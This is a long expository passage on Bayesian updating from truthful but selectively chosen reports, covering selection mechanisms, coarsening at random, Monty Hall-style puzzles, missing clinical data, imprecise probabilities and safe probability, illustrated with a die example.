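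In the earlier case of the friend who sometimes forgets to announce "odd" or "even", silence was not evidence about the roll, because he was equally likely to forget on every roll. Here silence is five times as probable if the parcel has not come as if it has. The strength of this evidence depends on the neighbour. If she never forgot, silence would rule E out, and if she had made no promise and never sent messages, it would not be evidence at all. It is hard to account for evidence of this kind without some form of protocol, because nothing happens at noon to prompt the man to revise his beliefs, and he has to know that a message was due.

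### What the larger space demands

The method gives the right answer when one knows the selection mechanism, but people often do not. Most versions of the prisoners' story leave out how the jailer chooses when he has a choice. Shafer says that a prisoner with no evidence about this cannot make a good Bayesian argument, and van Ommen and colleagues see the same gap in the die example when nobody has mentioned a coin. Not knowing the mechanism leaves a range of possible answers, but it does not justify returning to the naive one.

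The larger space can also be too big to use. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, a state specifies which of 100 people have a certain disease, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. A computer receives messages such as "at least 7 people have the disease". It cannot list the states that remain possible. It could store the messages instead, but checking whether a state is consistent with all of them may be hard, and after enough messages the computer may run out of memory. These difficulties arise even for naive conditioning. To condition on having received the messages, the computer would also need a probability, in each state, for every message the sender might have chosen.

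Sometimes one cannot describe the space until the message has arrived. Grünwald and Halpern take this point from van Fraassen's puzzle about Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in an area divided into Red and Blue territory. Headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular half of it. Before the call, she would almost certainly not have thought of this message, let alone considered how likely headquarters was to send it for each place she might be. She can construct a space afterwards, but then she must judge how probable the message was while already knowing that it came.

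Bayesians often say that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer thinks this advice is deceptive because it tacitly assumes a probability model of one's whole course of learning, and once this demand is stated, it is obvious that people often cannot meet it. He concludes that updating rules are one limited set of tools and that we also need ways to weigh evidence nobody anticipated.

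Shafer is more conciliatory in his earlier response. He observes that outside planned experiments and surveys, Bayesians do not really condition on news as it comes in. They base a prior on some of their evidence and condition on the rest, and they often look for the evidence for the prior after they have the evidence they condition on. Shafer allows that such an argument can be persuasive without a protocol, provided that they select the evidence without systematic bias. The guard's answer fails this condition, because whatever he says leaves the man who asked him among those who may die. The report from the friend with the die also fails it, because nothing he can report would exclude a 3 or a 4.

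Shafer wants to define an unbiased selection more precisely. But the obvious way is to describe a random process that does the selecting, and that would assume the missing protocol. This seems to limit the method, but it doesn't justify conditioning on content. Even a rough idea of what else one might have heard is enough to show that something is wrong with the naive answer to the die problem.

The reports form a partition because the friend makes exactly one of them, but the listener must also be able to tell which one it was in order to condition on it. Someone who only half hears the remark through a wall may not be able to tell.

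### Which changes of belief could be conditioning?

In the examples so far, a selection mechanism determined the posterior. One can also start with a posterior and ask whether any mechanism could have produced it. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, answered this question for a single change of belief, and philosophers now call the result the *superconditioning* theorem. In the form that Huttegger gives, a change from a prior P to a posterior P′ can be represented as conditioning on an event in some larger space if and only if there is a number B, at least 1, such that

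P′(s) ≤ B P(s) for every state s.

The condition is necessary because if conditioning on an event E in the larger space takes P to P′, the probability of s and E together is P(E) P′(s). This cannot exceed P(s), so the condition holds with B = 1 / P(E). For the converse, we can add to the state space an event that occurs in each state s with probability P′(s) / (B P(s)), which is at most 1 by the condition. (States with prior probability zero also have posterior probability zero and can be ignored.) The overall probability of this event is 1/B, and conditioning on it yields P′.

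When the number of states is finite, a suitable B exists as long as no state goes from zero probability to a positive one, which is a very weak requirement. The naive posterior after "at most 4" meets it with B = 3/2, and the construction then gives an event that is certain on faces 1 to 4 and impossible on 5 and 6. This event is the report of a friend who says "at most 4" whenever he truthfully can. The naive posterior after "at least 3" is correct for a friend who says "at least 3" whenever he truthfully can. Each naive update is therefore correct for some friend, but no one friend can have both habits. Huttegger's extension of the theorem to sets of posteriors rules out this pair of posteriors.

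The single-change theorem would also allow a listener who hears "at most 4" to come to believe, with credence 0.99, that the die shows a 6, leaving 0.002 for each of the other faces. This is conditioning in a space that includes a lamp that lights on every 6 and, with probability 1/495, on any other face. Someone who sees the lamp light should have exactly these credences. The listener has seen no lamp, but the theorem requires only that such an event could exist in some space, whether or not it is connected to anything she has observed.

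Grünwald and Halpern contrast their approach with that of Diaconis and Zabell. They start with a particular larger space, which describes how the information reached the person, and ask when the naive answer agrees with conditioning in that space. Their approach suits a person who wants to know what to believe after a report. She needs the probabilities of the report she actually received, and an artificial event constructed to fit her conclusion doesn't help her reach it.

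Applying the test to the whole set of possible posteriors makes it stricter, but bad changes of belief can still pass. In an example that Huttegger adapts from work by Kevin Dorst, someone will end up with one of two sets of credences. Each gives probability 9/10 to her having ended up with the other, so she will be badly wrong about which one she has. Yet if her prior is any average of the two, there is a larger space in which both changes are conditioning. Huttegger therefore treats the existence of such a space as at most a necessary condition for rational learning. The events in it may be mathematical artefacts that correspond to no evidence, and the theorem cannot be used to check their content.

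## When the content alone is enough

Suppose the listener asks her friend whether the roll is at most 4, and he looks at the die and says yes. The content of his answer is {1,2,3,4}, the same as when he volunteers the remark "at most 4". But this time he could only have said yes or no. The possible reports form a partition, so she is right to raise her credence in {3,4} from 1/3 to 1/2.

Now suppose she tosses a fair coin beforehand to decide whether to ask "Is it at most 4?" or "Is it at least 3?". There are four possible reports, a yes or a no to each question, and the contents of the two yeses overlap in {3,4}. Naive conditioning still gives the right answer after each report, so overlap does not always make it fail.

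Whether the content alone is enough depends on how the probability of the report varies with the state. When she tosses the coin, she hears yes to "Is it at most 4?" with probability 1/2 on each of the faces 1 to 4. When her friend picks his own remark, he has to say "at most 4" on a 1 or a 2 but can say something else on a 3 or a 4. *Coarsening at random* (CAR) is the condition that a report is equally probable in every state compatible with its content.

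Heitjan and Rubin introduced the condition in *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (1991) as part of a general model of rounded, censored and missing data. They wanted to know when a statistician may ignore the random process that made the data coarse. Gill, van der Laan and Robins worked out the condition's implications in *Coarsening at random* (1997), and some of these surprised people who had been routinely assuming it.

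### Why the condition is the right one

Let r be a report with content E and positive probability. Naive conditioning agrees with conditioning on r if and only if P(r | s) is the same for every state s in E with positive prior probability.

Suppose first that P(r | s) has the same value g in all these states. The friend speaks truly, so he makes the report only in states that belong to E, and P(r) is the sum of P(s) × g over those states, which is g P(E). Therefore

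P(s | r) = P(s) g / (g P(E)) = P(s) / P(E) = P(s | E).

For the converse, suppose that P(s | r) = P(s) / P(E) for every state in E. Then

P(r | s) = P(s | r) P(r) / P(s) = P(r) / P(E),

which does not depend on s.

The proof also shows that g cancels, so its size does not matter. Hearing a remark from a friend who makes it one time in a hundred when it is true gives the same evidence as hearing it from a friend who makes it every time it is true. Put another way, the condition is that the report and the state are independent given that the state lies in E.

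The condition can hold for one report and fail for another. If the friend says "at most 4" whenever he truthfully can, it holds for "at most 4" but fails for "at least 3". In *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2005), Jaeger distinguishes a local version of the condition, which applies to a single report, from a global version, which applies to every possible report. The local version is enough for someone who has heard a particular report and wants to know what to believe. Someone who plans to condition on the content of whatever report they hear needs the global version. From here on, "CAR" means the global version.

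Naive conditioning can be correct even if CAR fails at states with probability zero. If a loaded die never lands on 3 or 4, and the friend says "at most 4" on a 1 or a 2 and "at least 3" on a 5 or a 6, naive conditioning is correct. But extending CAR to the impossible faces would require him to make each remark with probability 1 on a 3, and those probabilities would add up to 2. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for categorical data*, calls the version of CAR that covers impossible states strong and the version that leaves them out weak. Gill and his co-authors had claimed that naive conditioning is correct if and only if the strong version holds. Jaeger found that their proof conditions on events of probability zero, and that the equivalence holds for the weak version instead.

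### Testing the possible reports

Grünwald and Halpern prove that a listener who knows nothing about her friend's habits can be sure that CAR holds only if the contents of the possible reports are disjoint. In that case, at most one report is true in each state, so a truthful friend has no choice about which to make. If two contents overlap, a truthful friend can violate CAR. Suppose that in some state where both reports are true, he never makes one of them, but he does make it in a state where the other is false. Hearing that report then rules out the shared state, but naive conditioning keeps it as a possibility.

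Even without a guarantee, CAR may still be possible, and Grünwald and Halpern give a test for this. If CAR holds, each report has a single number g, the probability that the friend makes it in any state where it is true. He makes exactly one report, so the numbers for the reports that are true in a given state must sum to 1. All the states in an atom make the same reports true, so we need one equation per atom. We write a matrix with a row for each atom and a column for each report, enter 1 where the report is true and 0 where it is false, and look for numbers g, none of them negative, that make every row sum to 1. For the die this gives:

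| Atom | "At most 4" | "At least 3" | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 | g₁ = 1 |
| {3,4} | 1 | 1 | g₁ + g₂ = 1 |
| {5,6} | 0 | 1 | g₂ = 1 |

The top and bottom rows require both numbers to be 1, but then the middle row sums to 2 instead of 1. No selection mechanism satisfies CAR here, as van Ommen and colleagues also note, so naive conditioning must give wrong probabilities after at least one of the two remarks.

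The prior affects the test only through which atoms it makes possible, since we leave out the rows for atoms with zero probability. If suitable numbers exist, a friend who makes each report with probability g whenever it is true satisfies CAR under any prior with the same possible atoms. If no such numbers exist, CAR fails under every prior that makes all those atoms possible. Loading the die without ruling out any faces therefore doesn't change the test's result. If there are two overlapping reports and the friend sometimes makes each, CAR requires the overlap to have probability 0 or 1.

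It is often clear, without solving any equations, that the test will fail. On a 1 the friend can say only "at most 4", while on a 3 he can say that or something else. CAR requires "at most 4" to be as probable on a 3 as on a 1, where it is certain, so the other report would have probability zero on a 3. Jaeger observes that the same thing happens whenever the reports true in one possible state are some but not all of those true in another.

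CAR can also be impossible without any such nesting. Jaeger gives an example with five states and six reports, which can be arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns. Each row and each column has its own state, in which the reports in that row or column are the true ones. CAR requires the numbers in every row and every column to sum to 1, but then all six would have to sum to 2 by rows and 3 by columns.

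Grünwald and Halpern had given several ways to show that CAR is impossible. Jaeger gives a complete criterion, which generalizes the counting argument about the grid. It compares any two lists of possible states, with repetitions allowed, by counting how many times each report is true in each list. CAR can hold, with every report having some chance of being heard, if and only if every pair of lists meets two conditions. If every report has the same count in both lists, the lists must have the same length. If some report has a lower count in one list than in the other, and no report has a higher count, the first list must be shorter.

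### Three remarks, two of them true

We can repair the die example by giving the friend a third remark, "neither 3 nor 4", whose content is {1,2,5,6}. Exactly two of his three remarks are now true on any roll.

| Atom | "At most 4" | "At least 3" | "Neither 3 nor 4" | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | g₁ + g₃ = 1 |
| {3,4} | 1 | 1 | 0 | g₁ + g₂ = 1 |
| {5,6} | 0 | 1 | 1 | g₂ + g₃ = 1 |

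The listener can condition on the content alone only if the friend makes each remark with probability 1/2 when it is true, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two true remarks. Her credence in {3,4} then rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after "at most 4" or "at least 3" and falls to 0 after "neither 3 nor 4". With a fair die she hears each remark with probability 1/3, so her expected future credence is 1/3, as Reflection requires.

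No bookmaker can plan a sure loss for a naive listener in this case, even if her friend does not use a fair coin. A plan that cost her money whatever the roll and whatever the remark would also cost her money if he did use one. But then naive conditioning would be the same as conditioning on the report, so each bet would be fair by the correct credences. Her expected total gain would be zero, which is impossible if she is certain to lose. Gallow's condition leads to the same conclusion. Anyone who knows that one of the remarks is false knows that the other two are true, so no group of remarks has breathing room.

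A listener who is safe from a sure loss can still have incorrect credences. Suppose the friend always says "at most 4" on a 3 or a 4 and tosses the coin only on other rolls. After "at most 4", the probability of {3,4} is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, but a naive listener will still say 1/2. A bookmaker who knew this habit could expect to profit from her over many rolls, though he could not be certain of profiting from any one.

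Jaeger describes a variant of the Monty Hall problem with the same structure. The contestant has settled on door A but has not yet said so when the host offers to make things easier for her and opens door B, which hides no prize. She assumes that his decision to open a door did not depend on where the prize was, and that he tossed a fair coin to choose between the two doors without it. He could have opened her door, so doors A and C now have probability 1/2 each, and switching gains her nothing. In the usual game he has to avoid her door, which is why conditioning only on the fact that door B has no prize gives her the wrong answer there.

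Grünwald and Halpern also work out every case with three reports, each of which has some chance of being heard. If the reports do not form a partition and no two have the same content, CAR requires exactly two of the three to be true in every possible state. The friend who sometimes forgets to announce "odd" or "even" meets this condition, because the content of his silence is always true and exactly one of the two announcements is true.

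CAR also restricts how often the listener hears each remark. In general P(r) = g P(E), so each of the three remarks about the die has half the probability of its content. If she heard "at most 4" on 60 per cent of rolls, CAR could not hold for any loading of the die that left all three atoms possible. Grünwald and Halpern find it rather unreasonable to expect the probabilities of events in the world to determine the frequencies of the reports in this way.

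### Choosing a sensor before looking

A listener can judge more easily whether CAR holds by knowing what kinds of process produce it than from the equations alone. One such process is *CARgen*, which Grünwald and Halpern describe in terms of sensors. Each sensor partitions the states and shows which cell contains the actual state. Someone picks a sensor at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the state, and reports what it shows.

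CARgen always satisfies CAR, because a report has the same probability in every state where it is true. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of the sensors that have the report's content as one of their cells. The listener who tosses a coin to choose her question is following CARgen, with one sensor that separates {1,2,3,4} from {5,6} and another that separates {3,4,5,6} from {1,2}. The forgetful friend is also following it, with one sensor that separates odd from even and another that has a single cell and so gives no information.

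But CARgen cannot produce the three remarks of the last example. The contents of any two remarks overlap, so no sensor could have both as cells, and no remark covers all six faces by itself. Grünwald and Halpern therefore extend the procedure to *CARgen\**, which can discard a reading and start again with a newly chosen sensor. The probability of discarding may depend on the sensor and its reading. The only constraint is that the overall probability that a round ends in a discard must be the same in every possible state.

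For the three remarks we need three sensors, and we choose each with probability 1/3.

| Sensor | Reading to report | Reading to discard |
|---|---|---|
| A | {1,2,3,4} | {5,6} |
| B | {3,4,5,6} | {1,2} |
| C | {1,2,5,6} | {3,4} |

Suppose the roll is a 3. Sensor A shows {1,2,3,4} and sensor B shows {3,4,5,6}, and the procedure reports whichever of these it gets. Sensor C shows {3,4}, which the procedure discards before choosing a sensor again. The probability of eventually reporting {1,2,3,4} is therefore 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. Whatever the roll, exactly one of the three sensors gives a reading that the procedure discards, so it reports each true remark with probability 1/2, and the constraint holds.

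Grünwald and Halpern prove in their Theorem 4.9 that CARgen\* can generate every distribution that satisfies CAR and no others. A procedure that used the state to draw a report with the required probability could do the same, but they regard this as cheating, since an experimenter can choose which sensor to consult and whether to discard its reading, but not what the sensor will show.

### How common are the other mechanisms?

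The constraint on CARgen\* is easy to break by changing the probabilities of its sensors. Suppose we choose sensor C with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each. On a 3 the procedure still reports "at most 4" half the time, but on a 1 it now does so only a third of the time. After "at most 4" the probability of {3,4} is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, so the naive answer of 1/2 is wrong. CARgen, by contrast, satisfies CAR whatever probabilities we give its sensors.

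Jaeger offers a simpler procedure that is equally general and equally sensitive to the choice of probabilities. We propose sets at random until one contains the actual state, then report that set. This satisfies CAR as long as a proposal has the same chance of containing the actual state, whichever state that is. For the three remarks, we propose each content with probability 1/3, and a proposal contains the actual state with probability 2/3 whatever the roll.

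Jaeger calls a mechanism robust if it still satisfies CAR after we change the probabilities of its random steps, as long as possible outcomes stay possible and impossible ones stay impossible. Jaeger's main theorem is that robust mechanisms generate exactly the distributions that CARgen generates. Statisticians call such data *coarsened completely at random*. Gill and his co-authors had reached the same class by a different requirement, since they thought that a natural procedure should use no more information about the state than it finally reveals. CARgen\* breaks this rule in our example, because when it discards the reading {3,4}, whoever is running it knows that the roll is 3 or 4, and the listener never finds out.

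Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random*, consider this notion of robustness too demanding. They start from a list of sets, with repetitions allowed, in which every state belongs to exactly k of the sets. Given the actual state, the procedure picks one of those k sets with equal probability and reports it. When k is 1, the list is a partition; the contents of our three remarks form a list with k equal to 2. Every mechanism that satisfies CAR is a random mixture of finitely many such lists, with the list chosen independently of the state. The only probabilities in the procedure are those of the uniform choice, which coins and dice can make without tuning.

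This result makes the three-remark case look less contrived than it does in Jaeger's analysis, since tossing a coin between two true remarks is ordinary. But Gill and Grünwald also show that some mechanisms need enormous lists. The largest k required grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so with 21 states, one mechanism needs every state to belong to 10,946 sets. Gill and Grünwald agree with Jaeger that mechanisms which satisfy CAR without being coarsened completely at random will be very rare in practice. A listener who wants to rely on the content should therefore look for a question that someone chose without regard to the answer.

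### Can the reports refute CAR?

Although CAR is restrictive, the reports alone can never show that it fails when there are finitely many states. Whatever the frequencies of the reports, some distribution over the states and some mechanism that satisfies CAR would produce them exactly. Gill and his co-authors, who proved this, summed it up as "CAR is everything", to which Grünwald and Halpern reply that "sometimes CAR is nothing".

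The die example shows how both slogans can be true. Suppose a stranger sees a long record of the friend's original two remarks, half of them "at most 4" and half "at least 3", and knows nothing about the die. CAR fits the record perfectly if the die lands only on 3 or 4 and the friend chooses his remark by tossing a coin. In its weak version, CAR also fits if the die never lands on 3 or 4. The stranger cannot rule out either possibility. But the listener knows that all six faces are possible, and CAR requires some of them to have probability zero, so she can reject CAR even though the record alone cannot refute it.

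Partial knowledge of the states can be enough to make CAR testable. In an example from *Ignorability for categorical data*, each individual may have one, both or neither of two traits. Under the model, the second trait matches the first with the same probability whether the first is present or absent. Some reports mention only one trait. For certain frequencies of reports, a large enough sample would lead a statistician to reject the strong version of CAR. The weak version would still fit the data, but only if the two combinations in which the traits disagree had probability zero.

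### Patients who drop out

These questions matter in medicine, where data are often missing. Grünwald and Halpern adapt an example from Scharfstein, Daniels and Robins about a trial in which patients take a new drug every week. Researchers measure blood pressure before and after the trial, but some patients drop out. The report gives the exact change for a patient who stays, but its content is the whole state space for one who leaves. CAR here means that patients are equally likely to drop out whatever their change in blood pressure would have been, so the drug's effects have the same distribution among those who leave as among those who stay.

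Suppose that in a simplified trial, 60 of 100 patients finish and 45 of those 60 improve. Under CAR, three quarters of the 40 drop-outs would also have improved, so the drug helps 75 per cent of patients. But if many of them left because the drug wasn't helping them, perhaps only 10 of the 40 would have improved, and the true figure is 55 per cent. The researchers would see the same data in both cases. The matrix test does not help either, because its equations have a solution for any drop-out rate. To decide whether CAR holds, the researchers need to know something about why patients leave. In a real study that Scharfstein and his co-authors discuss, the physicians judged that the drug's effect on drop-outs was very different from its effect on patients who finished.

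CAR can hold even when data go missing for a reason. Jaeger considers a clinic that gives a patient a second test only if the first comes back positive. Whether the second result is missing depends entirely on the first, which the clinic has on record. After a negative first test, the second is certain to be missing, whatever it would have shown. The possible reports form a partition, so the doctor can condition on their content.

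Survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to occur, also relies heavily on CAR. If a patient leaves a study after two years without a relapse, the researchers learn only that any relapse comes later. Researchers still have difficulty defining CAR exactly in this field. *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (2025) addresses several inconsistencies in how earlier work on survival under a given treatment characterized it.

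When CAR is doubtful, statisticians can model the missing data explicitly. The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* advises suspicion when important variables that govern the missingness are unavailable, or when respondents seem to differ from nonrespondents even after allowing for everything observed. It describes two main strategies. A *pattern-mixture model* specifies outcomes separately for people with and without missing data, for example by supposing that 25 per cent of the drop-outs in our imaginary trial would have improved. A *selection model* specifies how the chance of dropping out depends on the outcome. In that form, the same assumption is a drop-out rate of 18 per cent among patients whom the drug helps and 67 per cent among the rest.

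The data cannot confirm either figure, so analysts often try a range of values and see how much their conclusions change. Grünwald and Halpern mention a Bayesian version by Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein, in which a parameter measures how far the mechanism departs from CAR. An analyst who is unsure of the parameter's value puts a prior on it.

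## Updating when the selection mechanism is unknown

A listener who hears "at most 4" may not know how her friend decides what to say on a 3 or a 4. Naive conditioning must be wrong after at least one of his two possible remarks, and conditioning on the report requires knowing how likely he is to say "at most 4" in those cases. She could accept a range of answers, choose the answer that does best if the friend is as unhelpful as possible, or leave some of her credences unchanged. A Bayesian would tell her to estimate the friend's habits as well as she can.

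### Keeping every mechanism in play

Suppose prisoner a knows nothing about q, the probability that the jailer names b when a will live. After the jailer names b, a's chance of living is q/(1 + q), which goes from 0 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1. The *lower probability* of a proposition is the smallest probability it has under any distribution one has not ruled out, and its *upper probability* is the largest. For a's survival these are 0 and 1/2, and for c's survival they are 1/2 and 1.

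In *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon interpret lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true, and the upper probability is the least she would sell it for. A Bayesian would buy and sell at the same price. Someone whose range is 0 to 1/2 would pay nothing for the bet, would sell it for anything above 50 cents, and would do neither at prices in between.

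They derive the range for the game show, which has the same structure as the prisoners' puzzle. Take a bet that pays f(a) if a lives and f(c) if c lives. After the jailer names b, its lowest expected payoff is

½ f(c) + ½ min{f(a), f(c)}.

If c lives, the jailer has to name b, so this case always counts toward the expected payoff. If a lives, the jailer can choose whom to name, and the worst jailer for the bettor names b only if the bet pays less when a lives than when c lives. A bet that pays 1 if a lives and 0 if c lives has a lowest expected payoff of 0, which is the lower probability that a lives. Selling that bet pays −1 if a lives and 0 if c lives. The formula then gives −1/2, so the upper probability that a lives is 1/2.

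By the same reasoning, the probability of {3,4} after either remark can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The probability of a 3 alone ranges from 0 to 1/3. It is 1/3 after "at most 4" if the friend always says "at most 4" on a 3 and never on a 4.

De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that when the mechanism is unknown, naive updating is justified only when CAR cannot fail. Their condition is that every state that could produce the report can produce no other report. The report then has probability 1 in every state compatible with it, so CAR holds trivially. "At most 4" fails this condition because a 3 could also have led to the report "at least 3".

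The range can be much wider when no state forces the report. Suppose the friend can also say "neither 3 nor 4", so that every roll makes two remarks true. He might say "at most 4" only on a 3 or a 4, or only on a 1 or a 2, so after this remark the credence in {3,4} can be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same for any prior on which every face is possible, even if the die is loaded to land on 1 or 2 in 99 per cent of rolls. Admitting ignorance of how the friend chooses his remarks therefore seems to discard too much, since the listener knew a good deal about the die beforehand.

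### Missing test results

The *conservative updating rule* applies this approach to classification with missing data. A doctor, for example, wants to diagnose a patient whose record lacks some test results. The rule considers every way of filling in the missing results, conditions on each completed record, and takes the lowest and highest probabilities of each diagnosis. In symbols, if e stands for the results on record and r for a possible set of missing ones, the lower probability of diagnosis c is

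the minimum over r of P(c | e, r).

This assumes that once the doctor knows all the results, the fact that some had been missing is no further evidence about the disease. A clinic that skips an imperfect test for patients who look healthy may violate the assumption.

De Cooman and Zaffalon give an extreme example. One patient in a hundred has a disease, a test detects it without error, and the result is missing. Naive updating leaves the probability of disease at 1 per cent. But the clinic might lose only positive results, or only negative ones, so the conservative rule gives a range from 0 to 100 per cent, which is too wide to support a diagnosis. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients with a positive result have the disease, and 60 per cent of those with a negative one. The range is then 60 to 90 per cent, and the doctor can diagnose the disease without knowing why the result is missing.

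In general, the rule rejects a diagnosis only if some other diagnosis is more probable under every completion, so several may remain. Learning more about why data are missing can rule out more diagnoses but can never restore a rejected one.

### Ranges that widen whatever one hears

Before the friend speaks, the listener's credence in {3,4} is 1/3. Afterwards it covers the range from 0 to 1/2, whichever remark he makes. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example from Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2 before you see the first. Afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 1, because the second toss might be certain to match the first or certain to differ from it.

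This is a reasonable description of ignorance, but it can lead to strange decisions. A common rule for choosing with a set of distributions is the *minimax* criterion, which selects the act whose worst expected result is least bad. Suppose the listener can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 unless the roll is 3 or 4. Before the friend speaks, she expects to gain 6⅔ cents. After either remark, the probability of winning could be as low as 1/2, for an expected loss of 10 cents, so she refuses. If she knows that someone will offer her the bet after the remark, she should be willing to pay up to 6⅔ cents not to hear it. Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that people who decide this way would pay to avoid information.

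Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency by distinguishing two games against a bookmaker. In the first, the bookmaker chooses a distribution before the report arrives, and in the second, he chooses it after seeing the report. The listener who refuses the bet is playing the second game. After "at most 4" she fears that her friend always says this on a 3 or a 4, and after "at least 3" she fears that he always says that instead, but he can't have both habits. Suppose he always says "at most 4" when he can. If she accepts the bet, she loses 10 cents on average after that remark but gains 40 cents after "at least 3", which he says on a third of rolls. Her overall expected gain is again 6⅔ cents, as it is for every other mechanism.

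The two games agree if the set of distributions is *rectangular*, a condition due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, this means that any posterior that could follow one report can be combined with any posterior that could follow another. The die example fails this condition because posteriors of 1/2 after both remarks would require a prior of 1/2.

The same problem arises in the game show. After the host opens a door, de Cooman and Zaffalon find no strict preference between switching and staying, because switching gains nothing if this host always opens that door when he can. The contestant should remain undecided, though she would switch for any payment, however small. This is too cautious for someone who can plan ahead, since always switching wins more often than always staying under every mechanism.

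### Guarding against the worst mechanism

Van Ommen and colleagues find a single probability for each outcome by imagining a game between a quizmaster and a contestant. The outcome is random, with known probabilities. The quizmaster sees it and sends a true message about it, using any selection mechanism he likes. The contestant sees only the message and announces a probability for each outcome. A *loss function* measures how bad her prediction was. She tries to minimize the expected loss, and he tries to maximize it.

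Under *logarithmic loss*, a contestant who assigned probability p to the actual outcome loses −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2. The solution for the die is to predict as if the friend tossed a fair coin to choose between the two remarks when the die showed a 3 or a 4. After either remark, 3 and 4 each get probability 1/6, and the other two possible faces get 1/3 each.

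A listener who predicts in this way loses log₂ 3, about 1.58, on a 1, 2, 5 or 6, and log₂ 6, about 2.58, on a 3 or 4. Neither loss depends on which remark the friend makes, so her expected loss is 1.92 however he chooses. No other predictions can guarantee an expected loss this low, because if the friend does toss a coin, hers are the correct posteriors and any others have a higher expected loss. Naive conditioning always gives a loss of 2, so it does worse on average however the friend chooses.

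This guarantee also has a drawback. If the friend always says "at most 4" when he can, the expected loss would be only 1.67 for someone who knew this.

A condition called *reverse CAR*, or *RCAR*, characterises the quizmaster's best mechanism. It swaps the roles of states and reports in CAR, so that a state has the same probability after every report compatible with it. When there are two overlapping reports, the probability of the overlap must therefore be the same after both. Since the posteriors must average to the prior, this probability stays at its prior value.

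The worst mechanism can be a biased coin. If the remarks are "at most 5" and "at least 5", RCAR keeps the probability of a 5 at 1/6, which is correct only if the friend says "at most 5" on 80 per cent of the rolls that land on 5.

A quizmaster may also do best by never using some message. RCAR then adds the constraint that the probabilities of the outcomes in that message, as updated after the messages he does use, must not sum to more than 1. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and each message names two neighbouring outcomes. With logarithmic loss, the quizmaster never names the middle pair. After the messages he does use, the four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, so the middle two sum to 5/6 and meet the constraint. A contestant who hears the middle pair named anyway can give the second outcome any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and keep her guarantee.

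The worst mechanism can depend on the loss function, which is awkward if the result is supposed to be a credence. Suppose the listener has to predict which of four results occurred: "1 or 2", "3 or 4", 5, or 6. With logarithmic loss, her credence in {3,4} should be 1/3 whether she hears "at most 4" or "at least 3". With the Brier score, van Ommen and colleagues find a different worst mechanism, under which her credence should be about 0.38 after the first remark and 0.28 after the second.

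They also identify the families of messages for which this cannot happen, provided that the loss function treats all outcomes alike and meets some mild technical conditions. In *graph games*, every message names exactly two outcomes. *Matroid games* satisfy an exchange condition: if we remove from one message an outcome that a second message lacks, we can always replace it with an outcome that the second has and the first lacks, and the result is also a message. Games in which every message rules out exactly one outcome are matroid games. Monty Hall belongs to both classes, which helps explain why people can discuss it without mentioning a loss function. The die game with two remarks about the six faces belongs to neither. Its logarithmic and Brier answers agree when the die is fair, but they must differ for some loading of the die.

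Repeated betting provides a separate argument for logarithmic loss. Suppose the listener bets on many rolls, dividing all her money among the faces each time and reinvesting her winnings. Dividing it according to her predictions under logarithmic loss gives her the fastest guaranteed rate of growth, whatever the payoffs on the faces.

Van Ommen and colleagues accept that few real senders try to be as uninformative as possible. A newspaper wants to sell copies, and a company wants its results to look good. They defend the game as a way to limit the damage when nothing is known about the sender. This is a good reason to base decisions on the resulting probabilities, though it gives less support for believing them.

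### Leaving some credences alone

Suppose a doctor who is deciding between flu and tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address, and Grünwald and Halpern (2014) defend this choice in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. They prove that ignoring the address is minimax optimal if the doctor knows the probability of each disease, cannot rule out any connection between disease and address, and faces losses that depend only on the disease and the treatment. The treatment that is best given the known probabilities has the same expected loss under every possible connection. One possibility is that disease and address are independent, and in that case no other policy does better.

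A truthful friend with a die does not fit these assumptions, because "at most 4" rules out 5 and 6, and it would be absurd to keep giving each of them probability 1/6. But the argument still applies to the narrower question of whether the roll is in {3,4}. The friend may be tossing a fair coin, in which case his remark is irrelevant to that question, so a listener who keeps its probability at 1/3 has the best guarantee available.

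Ignoring the observation is also *reliable*, even when it is not minimax optimal. That is, the loss a listener expects from her chosen act equals its true expected loss, whatever the mechanism. This requires the stakes to be the same after every report. Suppose the friend never says "at most 4" on a 3 or a 4. A bookmaker who knows this sells the listener a $1 bet on {3,4} for 33 cents, but only after the friend says "at most 4". The listener considers the price fair and loses every time.

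Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, develops this idea into a general theory. A person may use a distribution she does not believe, but only for questions on which it is *safe*. Roughly, it is safe for a question if her predictions will be as good as she would expect if the distribution were true. The strongest form of safety requires her probabilities after each report to be correct under every mechanism she has not ruled out. A weaker form requires only that they average to the correct value. The weakest requires only that the correct value lie between her lowest and highest posteriors.

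Grünwald proves that naive updating is safe in the strongest sense if and only if the sets one might hear form a partition. This restates, in terms of safety, his earlier result with Halpern that only disjoint contents guarantee CAR. With the original two remarks, naive updating fails even the weakest test, because both posteriors for {3,4} are 1/2 while its prior probability is 1/3. One can therefore reject the naive answers to the die and Monty Hall problems before working out the right ones. Grünwald adds that conditioning on an isolated event is inherently unsafe for anyone who does not know whether the alternatives form a partition.

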